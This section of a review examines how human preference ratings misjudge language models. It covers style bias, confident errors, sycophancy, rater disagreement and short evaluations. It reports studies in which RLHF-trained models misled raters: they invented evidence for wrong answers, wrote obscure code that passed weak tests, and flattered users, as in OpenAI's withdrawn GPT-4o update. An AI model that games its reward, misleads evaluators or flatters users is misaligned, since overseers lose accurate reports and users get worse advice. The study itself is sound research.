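Adjusting for style did not bring the rankings closer to measured capability. The differences between the unadjusted and formatting-adjusted rankings are within the margin of error, and the full adjustment lowered the correlation on six of the seven benchmarks tested. Better models may also format their answers more clearly, so the adjustment may remove evidence of quality along with bias. To separate the two, researchers would have to change a response's presentation but keep its content the same.

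The importance of style also varies with the setting. On Compar:IA, the association between bold text and winning fell from 16% after one turn to 3% after several, although users who continue a conversation may differ from those who stop. In *Copilot Arena* (2025), which compares coding models, adjusting for length and response time barely changed the leaderboard's tiers.

### Confident mistakes

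Anthropic didn't tell its crowdworkers to check facts, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. Hosking and colleagues told their workers to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but the workers still missed most errors.

Tone made a difference. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or authoritatively, then compared the crowdworkers' reports with their own checks:

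| Tone of the responses | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 48 to 59 responses per tone, so the true error rates may not differ much between tones. But chance can't explain the gap between the error rates the two groups reported for the ordinary and authoritative responses.

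Workers may have missed some errors for lack of time. They received £0.60 for checking a pair of responses for several kinds of error. Their median earnings were more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

This bias could favour online methods if online training makes models sound more confident. Meta trained Llama 2 13B Chat with on-policy RLHF, while Cohere trained Command 52B off-policy on preference scores. At the same rated quality, the Llama model sounded more assertive. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The models also differ in size, data and developer. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

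Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes mistakes harder to spot. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained a second model of the same size to write programs. The first model's rewards came from a reward model trained on either Chatbot Arena votes or human judgements of similar arguments. The second model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

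People then judged whether the models' answers were correct, using 250 questions or problems for each task. The 35 raters for the question-answering task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. The last column shows how often raters accepted an answer that was wrong:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after PPO | Wrong answers accepted, before and after PPO |
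|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so a study that measured only approval would have reported progress that had not happened. After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The second model wrote programs that were harder to read, and some of the faulty ones passed every test the raters tried.

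Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up caused much of this effect. The training program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions lacked the information needed to answer them, and the reward model never received the passages. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its reward mainly by making its answers sound correct.

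When Chandna and colleagues restored the passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step, PPO raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the reward model based on Arena votes and did not repeat the human study. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, because the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

The reply weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It doesn't change the finding that raters accepted about two-thirds of the persuasive wrong answers. The time limit contributed to that figure, since most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens.

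PPO might be more prone to this problem than offline methods, because any persuasive habits that offline methods learn come mainly from their data. Wen and colleagues trained no offline policy, so their study can't show whether this difference matters. Measuring both approval and accuracy for each method could test this.

### Flattery

People can also prefer a response because it agrees with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in HH-RLHF's helpfulness data that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. In further tests, people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written response that endorsed a mistake over a correct one. Wen and colleagues point out that the human tests used responses from a model that had been told to deceive people. Those tests therefore show that people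 can prefer a sycophantic response, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants who asked for advice about personal conflicts. Those who received flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated the responses as higher in quality. In a rating study, those responses would have scored as more helpful, even though they may have made the participants' conflicts worse.

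This problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

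OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable user results. It later called that decision a mistake.

Chandna and colleagues distinguish between training on users' feedback and training on annotators' feedback. The difference matters for flattery because users rate responses to themselves, while annotators often rate responses to someone else. An annotator may notice that a model is praising a bad plan even if the person who made the plan does not. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers rated responses in their own conversations, so in this respect they were closer to users.

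A policy trained with DPO can learn flattery from stored preferences, and one trained online can discover new forms of it if the reward model scores them highly. Researchers could test for flattery by giving both policies questions that contain a user's mistaken opinion and counting how often each policy corrects it.

### Raters who disagree

Even careful raters can disagree about what is harmful. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes data that Google researchers collected to study this. In one part, 123 people in the United States rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. In another, people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, and each conversation received about 60 to 70 ratings. With so many ratings, researchers can compare how different groups judged the same conversation.

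A majority vote among three raters can hide a minority's view. Suppose one in five potential raters belongs to a group whose members all find a response harmful, and nobody else does. A random panel of three would include at least two people from that group only about 10% of the time, so the study would usually record the response as harmless.

Raters sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. Zhang and Çöltekin describe a comment that criticizes men for calling their girlfriends insulting names, and quotes the insults. Three people rated it inoffensive and two rated it offensive. The first group may have judged the comment's purpose and the second its words. Raters could split in the same way over an assistant's response that quotes hateful language to explain it.

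Disagreement among raters is hard to predict from text alone. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to do this, and their best predictions correlated with the actual disagreement at only .31 to .45 on three datasets. The models often underestimated disagreement on the most divisive texts, so researchers can't rely on them to decide which responses need more raters.

The choice of raters can also change which model wins. The PRISM dataset's creators found that model rankings depended partly on which people they sampled. The Bradley-Terry model treats differences between raters as noise, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cites a 2026 proof by Singh and colleagues that these differences can break a stability property of Bradley-Terry rankings.

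Human ratings used to compare training methods could favour whichever policy was trained on preferences similar to the raters' own. For example, an offline policy trained on American crowdworkers' choices might do better with American raters than with Indian ones, and an online policy trained on a model judge's choices might do better with raters who would make similar choices.

STABLEVAL, the method that Bonagiri and colleagues proposed in 2026, keeps some of the disagreement in the score by giving partial credit. If a response has a 60% chance of being correct, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 10% chance of being wrong, it receives

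$$0.6\times 1 + 0.3\times 0.5 + 0.1\times 0 = 0.75$$

points. A majority vote for "correct" would give it 1.

Bonagiri and colleagues tested STABLEVAL on about 6,700 judgements of responses from six 2023 language models. The 65 raters were unanimous on only 17% of the responses. To see how much the models' ranking depended on particular raters, the team repeatedly recalculated it from random subsets of raters. The standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.26 places with majority voting and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. With all raters included, both methods put the models in the same order.

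The method needs enough votes to estimate how each rater behaves. On a medical dataset with two raters, it was less stable than majority voting, with a standard deviation of 0.59 places compared with 0.50 for majority voting. On two other datasets, each comparing two systems, both methods were perfectly stable.

More stable rankings aren't necessarily more valid. STABLEVAL assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it can't correct a bias they all share, such as trust in confident text. Bonagiri and colleagues also warn that the method could obscure genuine minority views, since a rater who often disagrees with the others can look unreliable. Reporting separate results for each group of raters avoids this but requires enough votes from every group.

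### What a short conversation leaves out

Most ratings cover a brief exchange. On Compar:IA, 89% of the votes came after a single question and answer. Users can judge whether an answer looks useful, but they may not have followed the advice or run the code when they vote. Harm that appears later, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, doesn't affect the score.

Rare failures are also likely to be missing from the sample. If one in 10,000 of a policy's responses is dangerous, a study of 200 has about a 2% chance of including one. Even if none of the 200 is dangerous, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, the upper end of a 95% interval. Two policies could therefore have the same harmlessness rating even if one fails many times more often. Researchers look for rare failures more efficiently with prompts designed to provoke them, but the results don't show how often the failures happen in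 ordinary use.

Long tasks are harder still to judge. A model working as an agent may edit many files or take hundreds of steps, and a rater who sees only its final report has to trust the model's account. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment involved a much smaller version of this problem. In a pilot study, their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark used an average of 34 to check correctness. For larger programs, researchers could learn even less from a quick vote about whether the work was done properly.

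These limits could hide an advantage for either online or offline training. An online policy may have learned to recover from its own mistakes, which would help more in a long task than in a single answer. It may also have learned to exploit a weakness in its reward model that shows up only on unusual requests. Nie and colleagues' week-long tests with real users lasted longer than a rating study but measured engagement, not helpfulness.

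### What ratings do well, and how to improve them

Despite these faults, people's ratings contain information that other measures lack. People's reactions determine whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is insulting. Ratings can also expose faults in a reward model, as they did when Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare policies directly.

Raters notice many obvious problems. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowdworkers rated 900 responses from 1 to 5, and a separate group checked the same responses for ten types of error. Six types lowered the overall scores. Refusals of reasonable requests had the largest effect, and factual errors had a much smaller one. Fewer than 1% of the responses contained harmful content, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether overall ratings capture harmlessness.

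Non-experts' votes also at least roughly reflect differences between strong models. Compar:IA's votes correlate at .72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, well above chance. But these models varied widely in ability, and voters did not always prefer the more capable one. In July 2026 the site's unadjusted ranking placed Gemini 2.5 Flash fifth and Gemini 3.1 Pro fifteenth, although they scored 140 and 155 on the index. Flash was still ahead in the style-adjusted ranking. Policies fine-tuned from the same starting model may be even closer in ability than these two, so the overall correlation is a poor guide to how well non-experts can rank them.

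Researchers can reduce several of these errors by asking narrower questions, as Dai and colleagues did when they separated helpfulness from safety. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who had just checked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. This can be useful if the listed errors are the ones that matter, but it also means the checklist influences the result. A narrow question doesn't help raters who lack the time or knowledge to answer it, as the missed factual errors show.

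Expert raters can find mistakes that others overlook, and paying for correct answers gives raters a reason to look. Wen and colleagues paid their question-answering raters $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The raters' high error rates suggest that the incentive could not make up for the three-minute limit. To set the benchmark's correct answers, three to five people had worked on each question without a time limit.

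Collecting the roughly 785 decisive votes needed to detect a 55% win rate would take 13 hours if raters spent one minute on each, but 131 hours if they checked more carefully and spent ten. Researchers could instead collect quick votes on every prompt and have experts check a random sample. They could then apply the correction for combining model judges' votes with human votes, treating the quick votes as the model's and the experts' verdicts as the human votes. This would estimate how far the quick votes are biased towards one training method, provided that the experts are right and don't know which method produced which response.
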